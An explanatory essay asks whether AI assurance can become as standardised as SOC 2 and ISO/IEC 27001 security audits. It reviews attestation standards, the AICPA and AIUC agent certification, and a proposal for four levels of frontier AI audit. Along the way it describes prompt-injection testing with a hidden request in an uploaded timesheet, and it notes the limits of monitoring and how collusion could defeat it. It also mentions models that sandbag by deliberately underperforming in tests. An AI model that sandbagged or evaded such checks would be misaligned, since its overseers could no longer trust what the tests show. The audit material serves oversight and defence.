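# Whether AI assurance will become as standardised and auditable as cybersecurity and privacy assurance

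## What an attestation is, and how security and privacy assurance work

AI assurance means gathering evidence so that other people can justifiably rely on a claim about an AI system or the organisation that builds or runs it. It includes audits, signed reports and certificates. Software security has had established forms of assurance for years. A business that buys software can ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, which a US accounting firm signs, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and know roughly what to expect. AI has newer counterparts, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023. People in the field disagree about whether these will become equally routine, whether the most capable models need a deeper kind of audit, and whether a standardised AI audit would measure anything that matters.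 They all argue by comparison with security and privacy assurance, so it helps to know how those work.

Suppose a company is choosing between two suppliers of payroll software. Either would hold its employees' salaries and bank details, and the company has no practical way to inspect their systems. One supplier returns a security questionnaire, and the other sends a SOC 2 report. The questionnaire contains only the supplier's own account of itself. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2024) cites a Cyentia Institute study in which 84% of companies used such questionnaires, but only 34% of the professionals who manage supplier risk found them useful. (CBIZ is in the SOC audit business, so it stands to gain if questionnaires look less useful.) The SOC 2 report describes the supplier's system, the safeguards the supplier claims to have, how an outside accountant tested them and which tests found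 failures. It does not show whether the supplier will suffer a breach next year, or whether the supplier without a report is less secure.

### The parts of an attestation

An attestation, such as a SOC 2 report, is a signed report in which an independent examiner gives a conclusion on a claim, using stated criteria. The general rules come from accountancy. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, sets out the parts of an attestation. The responsible party, in the payroll case the supplier's management, answers for what is being examined. The examiner, whom accountants call the practitioner, must be independent. The report should raise the confidence of its readers, or "intended users". The claim might be that the supplier's access controls worked throughout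 2026, and the criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the conclusion must be in writing.

The supplier usually also hires and pays the examiner. The standard allows this and relies on codes of ethics and quality control within the examiner's firm to keep the examiner honest.

Before accepting a job, the examiner must establish that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, that readers will have access to them, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. For example, "We close a leaver's accounts within one day" passes, but "Our software is secure" fails because nobody has said what would count as secure. If the supplier cannot fix the problem, the examiner must decline the job unless the law requires it. Even then, the examiner may not present the result as an engagement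 under the standard.

In an attestation, someone other than the examiner, normally the supplier, measures the subject, and the examiner checks the result. If the examiner measures the subject and presents the outcome, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants calls this a direct engagement. A laboratory that runs its own tests on an AI model and publishes the scores is doing something closer to a direct engagement than to a SOC 2 examination.

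Examiners can offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the examiner reduces the risk of endorsing a false claim to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the controls operated effectively. This requires studying the internal controls behind the claim, evaluating their design, and confirming that they exist by doing more than asking staff. For limited assurance, the examiner accepts a higher risk of endorsing a false claim. They need only consider how the supplier prepared its claim, and investigate further if something looks wrong. They then report only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

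American accountants call the stronger service an examination and the weaker one a review. A review uses the same kind of evidence as an examination, but less of it, mostly from questioning staff and analysing figures, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). US rules forbid accountants to perform a review of internal control, so SOC 2 has no review version. Every SOC 2 report therefore aims at reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, which still leaves some risk of error.

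None of this is specific to security. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes the layers of the US standards: a foundation for every attestation, a layer for the level of service and, for some subjects, a layer of subject-specific rules. An accountant could in principle attest to a claim about an AI system under the first two layers alone, if suitable criteria and evidence existed. Subject-specific rules take longer to introduce. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, proposed new sections on sustainability information in February 2026, and they would take effect in June 2029 at the earliest, though firms could adopt them sooner.

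### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for SOC 2. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that a 2022 edition revised the guidance but left the criteria unchanged. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* counts 61 criteria. One requires an organisation to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information to authorised staff "to meet the entity's objectives".

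In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the supplier's own commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. The commitments come from contracts, service agreements and public statements. The availability category, for example, sets no minimum level of performance. One payroll supplier may promise 99% uptime and another 99.99%, and both can receive a clean opinion on availability. A buyer comparing their dependability therefore has to read the promises as well as the opinion.

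The supplier first decides which system the examination will cover and which of the five categories in the title to include. It then designs its own controls, since the criteria specify outcomes but not how to achieve them. The AICPA supplements each criterion with "points of focus", which are prompts that nobody has to check off one by one. The 73 SOC 2 reports that CBIZ analysed each contained between 34 and 382 controls, with an average of 124.

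Management then writes a description of the system, following a separate set of description criteria. It also signs an assertion that the description is accurate, that the controls were suitable and, where the report covers this, that they worked. This assertion gives the auditor a claim to test. For example, a control might require that people who leave the organisation lose access within one day. The auditor might obtain a list of everyone who left during the period, check that it is complete, sample 25 names, and compare each departure date with when the account was closed. If 24 accounts were closed in time and one stayed open for a week, the auditor records an exception.

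Exceptions are common. CBIZ found at least one in 54.9% of 193 reports, which included both SOC 2 reports and SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect customers' financial accounts. About one in eight exceptions involved failing to remove leavers' access on time. A single exception does not necessarily change the auditor's overall opinion, but if the failures are serious enough, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls were satisfactory except for the problems described. The term comes from financial auditing. *AS 3105*, a standard from the US audit regulator, PCAOB, distinguishes a qualified opinion from an adverse one, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole do not present the company's position fairly. Of CBIZ's 193 reports, 10.9% carried a qualified opinion. Some reports had eight to ten exceptions but still received an unqualified opinion,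 and auditors do not have to explain why, so a buyer who reads only the opinion can miss the exceptions.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the supplier has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of a given date. A supplier could pass a Type 1 examination with good written procedures that nobody follows. A Type 2 report covers a period, most often twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, with a list of the tests and their results. The leaver test above belongs in a Type 2 report.

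Much can also lie outside the examination's boundary. The payroll supplier probably rents its servers from a large cloud company, and the auditor may leave out that company's controls, which is called a "carve-out". The buyer then needs the cloud company's report too. CBIZ found that 96% of reports in which suppliers relied on other providers used only carve-outs.

A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate, although suppliers often advertise "SOC 2 certification". Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, corrected the usage in an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She explained that an examination can cover any combination of the five categories, so a uniform badge would wrongly imply that every supplier had passed the same test. The supplier may share the report only with certain readers. *Comparison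 of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists them, including customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators, provided they know enough about the system to understand the report.

### An ISO/IEC 27001 certification

ISO/IEC 27001 leads to a certificate. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its processes. They cover how the organisation identifies risks to information, assigns responsibility for them, chooses measures against them and reviews whether the whole arrangement still works.

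The organisation first assesses its risks and decides how to treat them. It then records which of the standard's reference controls apply, and why, in a statement of applicability. There are 93 reference controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological), according to TrustNet, a compliance vendor. An organisation need not adopt all of them. For example, a firm with no offices can leave out controls on office doors if it justifies the omission.

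The audit has two stages. At stage 1 the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. At stage 2 the auditor watches the system in operation and evaluates whether practices and controls function as both the standard and the organisation's internal rules require, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains. BSI's *How to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001* and ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained* both describe a two-stage audit with an optional rehearsal before it. BSI and ISOQAR are certification bodies that compete for the same customers, so their agreement is a small piece of evidence that the procedure is standard. After certification the auditor returns each year for a surveillance audit, and the organisation must be recertified after three years.

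Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditors check the certification bodies. Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom the accreditor is UKAS, and ISOQAR advises customers to insist on a certification body with UKAS accreditation. A buyer can therefore trace a certificate from the supplier to the certification body and then to the accreditor.

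Each scheme gives the buyer a different kind of document. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally states the scope and dates without any test results, so it is easy to recognise but provides little evidence. A Type 2 SOC 2 report includes the tests but takes hours to read properly.

### Privacy assurance is less settled

The title's comparison runs together two fields that have come different distances. Privacy has several instruments, and they do not examine the same thing.

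SOC 2 has a privacy category, with criteria on notice, consent, collection, use and deletion of personal information, access by the people concerned, disclosure, accuracy and monitoring. Few suppliers choose it. All 73 SOC 2 reports in the CBIZ sample covered security and 64.4% covered confidentiality, but only five (6.8%) covered privacy. CBIZ attributes this partly to the workload, since privacy adds 18 criteria and confidentiality adds two. The auditor judges the supplier against its own privacy objectives, so a supplier can meet them even if its privacy notice promises little. The AICPA also notes that accountants generally do not use these criteria to report on compliance with laws.

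ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy counterpart of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation manages personal data. It first appeared in 2019 as an extension to ISO/IEC 27001. Web privacy seals are older and looser. Private programmes license these badges to websites that meet their rules, which differ from badge to badge.

Certification under Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, comes closest to what a layperson might expect of a privacy certificate. It attests that particular processing activities comply with the law's requirements, according to the law firm ECIJA. A certificate for one activity, such as the monthly payroll run, does not cover the rest of the company. This form of certification is still being developed. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together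 the national privacy regulators, did not approve the Europrivacy scheme for companies outside Europe that receive personal data from Europe until April 2026. National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers* (2026) reported the decision, and the EDPB's *Certification* page lists two opinions on Europrivacy from that month, one on its use as a European seal and one on its use for transfers. The certificate alone is not enough for a transfer, as Europrivacy acknowledges, because the company that receives the data must also make binding and enforceable commitments.

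So a buyer who asks for security assurance can expect one of two familiar documents, while a buyer who asks for privacy assurance may get any of four, with different meanings. Because security assurance is more standardised than privacy assurance, AI assurance could match privacy assurance and still be well short of security assurance.

### Management, controls and behaviour

An examiner can assess how an organisation is managed, whether a system's controls operate, or how the system behaves. Much confusion about AI audits comes from treating these three as one. For payroll software, examining management means checking whether somebody is responsible for the risk of a data leak and reviews it. Examining controls means checking whether departing staff lost their access within a day. Examining behaviour means checking whether the software calculates the right pay and withstands an attacker.

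Good results on one kind of assessment do not guarantee good results on another. Suppose the payroll supplier adds an AI assistant to answer employees' questions. The company may have a diligent risk committee and a filter for personal data that runs on every reply, and the assistant may still disclose a colleague's salary when an employee phrases the request in an unusual way. A management audit and a control audit could both correctly reach a clean conclusion despite this failure.

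ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly about management, with some testing of controls at stage 2, and a Type 2 SOC 2 report is mainly about controls. Both cover how a system behaves much less. SOC 2 comes closest in its processing integrity category, which concerns whether a system does its work completely, accurately and on time. Even there, the auditor tests the controls that should produce accurate results, against the supplier's own objectives. The category appeared in 13.7% of the SOC 2 reports in the CBIZ sample. SOC 2 does little to establish that ordinary software behaves well, so an AI equivalent would have to go further to establish that a model does.

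### What "as standardised and auditable" means

Assurance is standardised when it has shared criteria and comparable reports, and auditable when it has repeatable evidence and qualified auditors who are themselves subject to checks. Security assurance meets all four conditions fairly well but none perfectly, so AI assurance only has to match what security assurance achieves in practice.

Criteria count as shared when different examiners judge the same kind of claim against the same published benchmarks. The 61 Trust Services Criteria and the text of ISO/IEC 27001 are shared in this sense, though they leave room for judgement because each organisation selects its own controls.

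Evidence is repeatable when a second competent examiner, using the same records and the same test, would get the same result. The leaver test is highly repeatable because a departure date and the time an account closed do not depend on who reads them. Two auditors may still differ in judging whether one late closure in 25 matters.

Reports are comparable when a reader can use them to see how suppliers differ. Every Type 2 SOC 2 report has a system description, a management assertion, an auditor's opinion and a list of tests with results, which makes comparison easier. But comparing two reports still takes some expertise, because the categories and layout vary between suppliers. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) comes with a note that suppliers may present the required information in a variety of formats.

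US state laws reserve SOC 2 work for licensed accountants, and other accountants inspect samples of it through peer review. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), if a reviewer sees signs of elevated risk, such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may pull about five of an accounting firm's SOC 2 engagements, led by different partners, and compare them for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Work that fails to meet professional standards counts as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality system or submit completed work to an outside party. Subject experts also re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions. For ISO/IEC 27001, accreditation provides the equivalent check.

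## The view that AI assurance will follow the path of security assurance

People who hold this view expect that buyers will one day ask AI suppliers for an assurance report as routinely as they now ask for a SOC 2 report. Its supporters include accountants' institutes, firms that already carry out security audits, and some specialist AI auditors. They argue that the general attestation standards apply to any subject with suitable criteria, and that security was as vague a subject as AI safety is now until accountants and standards bodies wrote criteria that auditors could test against. On this view, the auditors, the bodies that check them and the buyers who read their reports already exist, so AI needs new criteria but no new institution to apply them.

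### A framework that lacks criteria

Shea Brown's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Brown runs BABL AI, which audits AI systems under the international attestation standard ISAE 3000. He worries that people working on AI audits are trying to settle from scratch what makes an auditor independent and a report credible, when accountants have worked on both questions for decades. Critics of the comparison with financial audits object that AI systems change, unlike balance sheets. Brown accepts the difference but thinks an audit depends on how a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion are related, whatever the claim is about.

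A developer might claim that its software for ranking job applicants treats men and women alike. A specialist firm would run the software on thousands of applications and measure the results. An independent practitioner would then examine that measurement and sign a conclusion, and an employer or regulator would rely on it. ISAE 3000 already has a role for each of these parties, including the specialist, whom accountants call the measurer or evaluator. The practitioner has to know enough to judge the measurement but does not have to make it.

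"Fair" is as vague as "secure", but an auditor can check whether selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance. Auditors can presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body has issued them, as with international accounting standards. Most criteria for AI were not issued by such a body but developed for a single engagement, so the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable.

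Brown is mainly interested in how systems behave. An organisation can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. Brown would use such certificates to judge how organisations are run, and attestation for claims about particular systems.

The AICPA and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, took a similar position in a joint paper in July 2025. The press release, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to help close a gap in public trust. The paper is more cautious, judging by the summary in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. It warns that "AI audit" is used for many kinds of work, some done by consultancies that may not follow accountants' professional standards.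 It also identifies two obstacles. Qualities such as fairness and explainability lack suitable criteria, so readers can interpret a conclusion however they like, and AI systems change, so evidence about them may soon be out of date.

The paper proposes ways to work around both. The report could cover a set period, perhaps six months or a year. The supplier, or whoever commissions the work, could select the criteria, and accountants could bring in data scientists or AI engineers where they lack expertise. These measures would let an engagement go ahead, but would not make its report comparable with others. If each supplier helps to choose the criteria, two clean reports on similar products may mean different things. SOC 2 has a milder form of this problem, because suppliers set their own commitments but are all assessed against the same published criteria.

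### What security assurance offers as a precedent

Brown notes that environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting all needed similar work on methods before they reached their present state. The security case is encouraging because SOC 2 auditors can test each supplier's controls without an agreed definition of "secure". An AI equivalent could likewise avoid defining "safe". It could require a named person to approve every change of model, or a filter to check every reply before an employee sees it, and an auditor could sample the records.

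The AICPA has started to revise the security criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA had opened a consultation, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives the deadline for comments as January 15, 2027. KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Some AI assurance may therefore be part of an ordinary SOC 2 report instead of a separate AI document.

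Sustainability assurance is a less encouraging precedent. The AICPA's proposed rules for it are more than two years from taking effect, and AI rules that took as long could easily describe systems that suppliers had already replaced.

The claim that the auditors already exist is easier to confirm. Schellman, an American accounting firm, sells SOC reports, ISO certifications and AI services together. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on newer AI standards because some controls overlap. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that AI audits will resemble SOC engagements in some respects, whatever they are called. Supkis Cheek, a senior vice-president at the accounting software company Caseware, told the magazine that the company uses the term "evaluation report" because some places regulate the word "assurance".

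*The trust problem with AI*, from CPABC, the accountants' body in British Columbia, stresses accountants' experience in judging controls against criteria, but says it would be "naïve" to expect them alone to offer AI assurance.

AI assurance would also inherit the weaknesses of the existing system. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, auditors describe how a few accounting firms, working through software vendors' networks, could sign large numbers of cheap SOC 2 reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but the AICPA also instructs peer reviewers to look for such reports. Template reports would do more damage in AI, where most buyers know less about what a proper test involves.

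### The European platform audits

Brown's best evidence that the framework can handle algorithms is the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels. BABL AI had lobbied for that approach, and Brown considers it vindicated.

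According to Brown, the audits went well on questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies, which the Big Four firms that took part could handle. But there were hardly any criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each audit firm wrote its own, based on the text of the law and its own ideas of what would be sufficient.

This shows that a regulator can require companies that run complex algorithms to obtain attestation, and that auditors can provide it. It gives little support to the idea that compulsory audits lead to standardised criteria. The law created demand, and the audit firms met it with private criteria. Somebody still has to turn those into a shared set, and the firms have little reason to do so if they regard their own methods as a selling point.

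Brown expects the same problem in American states. In April 2026 Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether the state could set up a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would assess AI systems. The study must consider what measures of risk exist and how people test whether safeguards work. Brown thinks the legislators should begin with ISAE 3000, which already sets out who may verify a claim, what evidence they need and how they report, but does not supply the measures of risk.

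### The AICPA and AIUC offering

The most direct test of this view so far is an offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a young company that certifies and insures AI agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes agents as AI systems that plan and act with some independence, for example by browsing the web or writing code. The AICPA announced the offering on its *Audit & Assurance* page on October 18, 2026, under a headline about auditors meeting "urgent demand". *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. They are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit & assurance* page.

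The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A SOC 2 examination would cover the controls around the payroll supplier's AI assistant, such as limits on who can change its software, but the examiner would not normally try to trick the assistant into disclosing somebody's salary.

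AIUC-1 adds that kind of test. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, explains in *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* that testers test the deployed system rather than rely on a policy describing it. They try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and they look for data leaks. A tester might upload a timesheet with a hidden request for the whole department's pay and see whether the assistant discloses it.

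AIUC-1 combines quarterly retests with annual recertification because suppliers keep changing their models and prompts, the written instructions that steer the models. A SOC 2 auditor can sample events from across twelve months of records, but a test of an agent applies only to the version tested, and the result may no longer hold if the supplier switches to a new model the following week. Quarterly testing shortens the time between a change and the next test but does not eliminate it. AIUC also updates the standard each quarter to keep up with new attacks, so certificates issued a year apart may rest on different requirements.

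KPMG has already had one of its internal agents certified under AIUC-1. According to CFO Dive, the agent interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told the publication that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not give immunity from risk. A buyer would need to know which version of the agent KPMG submitted, and Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that an AIUC-1 audit covered.

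The offering supports part of the argument, because the accountants could use an existing kind of examination and add a partner's technical tests. But the tests of behaviour come from AIUC, a new company outside the profession. Zeltser explains that under AIUC-1, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. Brown's scheme allows for an outside specialist who does the measuring, but here the specialist also sets the criteria, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI needs no new institution.

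### Whether anyone can write criteria for behaviour

Nearly everyone quoted so far would benefit if this view prevailed. The AICPA's members would perform the examinations. BABL AI audits systems under the standard that Brown recommends, and PwC, another Big Four firm, sells a service called Assurance for AI. PwC's Deanna Byrne says that boards, regulators and customers want confidence that AI is "effective, fair, accountable and trustworthy". Each of those four terms would need to be defined before it could serve as a criterion under ISAE 3000.

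Their interest is a reason to look harder at the claims that would bring them work, above all the claim that existing professionals should do AI assurance. It does not make the argument wrong, and both Brown and the joint paper admit that criteria are missing. Other people are already building alternatives. Brown mentions that the British government has committed £11 million to an AI assurance fund and convened a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future profession. Brown sees this as compatible with ISAE 3000, and it may be, but it suggests that the government does not think the present profession is enough.

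The argument depends most on whether people can write suitable criteria for an AI system's behaviour as well as for process. Without criteria for behaviour, attestation standards, trained auditors and willing buyers are of little use for judging it. Brown calls the problem hard but tractable. The security precedent helps less here because security auditors mostly avoided this problem by testing controls. Security does have a test of behaviour, the penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but Sensiba lists it as a separate service from SOC 2.

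Suppose a proposed criterion requires the payroll assistant to disclose another employee's pay in no more than ten replies to a published set of 10,000 requests. Most readers would understand this criterion. It is reliable if different testers get nearly the same count from the same version, and neutral if the supplier did not pick the requests. Completeness is much harder to achieve. In the leaver test, the auditor can work from a complete list of departures, but nobody can list every way an employee might ask about a colleague's salary, and a dishonest employee will look for one that the testers missed.

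Such criteria are still useful, because a buyer would learn more from that test than from a promise that the assistant is safe, and a standards body could add new requests as people discover new tricks. The view is therefore most convincing for management and controls, where AI assurance can largely copy security assurance, and for narrow claims about behaviour, such as selection rates or resistance to known attacks. For broad claims, such as that an agent will not cause serious harm, supporters are predicting that somebody will write suitable criteria. Neither the European audits nor the AIUC pilot has produced them yet.

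## The view that the most capable AI needs a deeper kind of audit

The payroll supplier's assistant probably runs on a model rented from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Neither a SOC 2 examination of the supplier nor an AIUC-1 audit of the assistant would show how the developer decided that the model was safe to release, or how easily somebody could steal it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders need audits of the developers, by auditors with much deeper access to confidential information than outside evaluators have now. They think an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

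They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and they focus on developers that keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private. Auditors would check these companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

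Miles Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI, mostly on policy, and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that launched alongside the paper in January 2026. AVERI researches auditing standards and promotes policies that would lead developers to accept audits. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an audit firm. By its launch, it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million goal, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

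AVERI's funders include AIUC, which sells AI certification and insurance and would gain if more people expected AI audits. Two AIUC employees co-wrote the paper. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC values auditing as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides most of AVERI's money, though Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models.

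### Why audit the whole company

The case for a wider scope is based on the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor reaches a correct finding about part of a company and treats it as true of the whole.

An audit of one product can miss serious risks. A developer runs many models, including versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might rightly find the best-known product well controlled while a riskier model runs inside the company. The same model can also become more dangerous when the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many smaller actions together. And if a company guards its public service well but protects its model weights poorly, a thief could take the weights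 and run the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

On this view, auditors should therefore examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because training a large model takes many chips, so unexplained computing may be a sign of an undisclosed model. Governance matters partly because an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what pressure, can better judge how far to trust it. Such an audit would cover management, controls and behaviour in a single engagement, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 does.

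### The four assurance levels

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how confident a sceptical reader can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels are not safety grades, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
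| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

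Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and releases none without adequate safeguards. The level of the audit determines what an auditor could say about this claim.

At **AAL-1**, a small team examines one system. It sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also runs private tests, reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff about who answers to whom. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The team could catch an obvious mismatch between the company's policies and its documents, but it accepts most of what management says without checking it. AAL-1 therefore gives no protection against deliberate concealment, and it can miss abilities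 that take skill to draw out of a model. The paper concedes that some standards in other fields would not count this as an audit.

At **AAL-2**, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get "gray-box" access (a partial view of the model's inner workings), along with samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents and the company's unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. In the example, they could establish whether the developer ran the tests it describes, followed its release procedure and reported unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. They still assume that their samples are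 representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

At **AAL-3**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Auditors have "white-box" access, including to the weights and training data, and they see internal communications about safety. They review major decisions as the company makes them, while automated monitoring checks for changes in the models. They also track the company's computing closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. This should expose most concealment and corner-cutting, but it could fail if someone compromised the monitoring or if several parties colluded. A person who believed the company would take any chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

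At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, and chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they are running. Inspectors destroy sample chips to look for tampering, whistleblowers can earn bounties, and other specialists try to defeat the checks. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because the idea comes from arms control, and says that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it. AAL-4 should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs, but not evasion techniques that its designers did not imagine.

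Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not say who should reach AAL-3 or AAL-4, but they ask the leading developers to start pilots.

It places the best current practice at AAL-1 and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. Most outside evaluators have no more access than ordinary users. Those with greater access usually get a few weeks, and sometimes only days.

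The first two levels of the scale resemble ones that accountants already use. AAL-1 shares its name with their limited assurance, and the paper's glossary matches AAL-2 to reasonable assurance, the level of every SOC 2 report. For now, then, the paper recommends roughly the confidence that accountants already offer, applied to a much larger and less familiar subject. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 would provide something that ordinary assurance does not.

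### What the proposal keeps from security assurance, and what it rejects

The paper keeps much of the model used in security assurance. It proposes that auditors state their level of assurance, follow a standard process and write reports with a common structure. It also proposes accreditation for auditors and an oversight body like the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. It recommends penetration testing because a determined attacker often finds what a checklist misses. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, and the paper treats SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 as mature for ordinary security. It finds much less outside scrutiny of problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights.

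The paper argues against letting the client set the limits of an audit. In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier chooses which system and categories are covered. The paper wants auditors to choose their own measures and widen the inquiry if something looks wrong. As a warning from finance, it cites Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm could therefore audit work it had helped to design, and it had a reason to keep the client happy. The paper proposes limiting how much an audit firm earns from one client, separating auditing from consulting, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

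They also think periodic reviews go out of date too quickly. This is only partly fair to security assurance, which has Type 2 reports and annual ISO visits, but a developer can change a model at any time. They therefore propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. A certificate would lapse or go under review when one of its assumptions stopped holding. Aviation has a similar rule that an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Product safety oversight also continues after a sale, since regulators spot-check goods and can order recalls.

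The paper's third objection is to relying on what management says. Its main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management. European product rules, a more encouraging comparison, let manufacturers declare for themselves that most products comply, but require an accredited outside body to assess high-risk ones. The paper recommends a similar division for AI, with deeper checks where an error would do more harm.

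These comparisons also give some reason for caution. Financial auditors see confidential records and have a long professional tradition, yet the paper says they have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It argues that an audit must either openly exclude deception, as AAL-1 and AAL-2 largely do, or include unusually deep access and testing. This is a sensible way to avoid overselling the lower levels, but AAL-3 is still meant to detect deliberate deception, which financial audits do badly even after more than a century of practice.

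### Cost and secrecy

Audit fees are unlikely to deter the largest developers, which raise billions of dollars from investors, but the authors accept that some small companies might abandon a product because they could not afford even a basic audit. The authors expect automation to lower the cost, although auditors may spend the savings on more testing.

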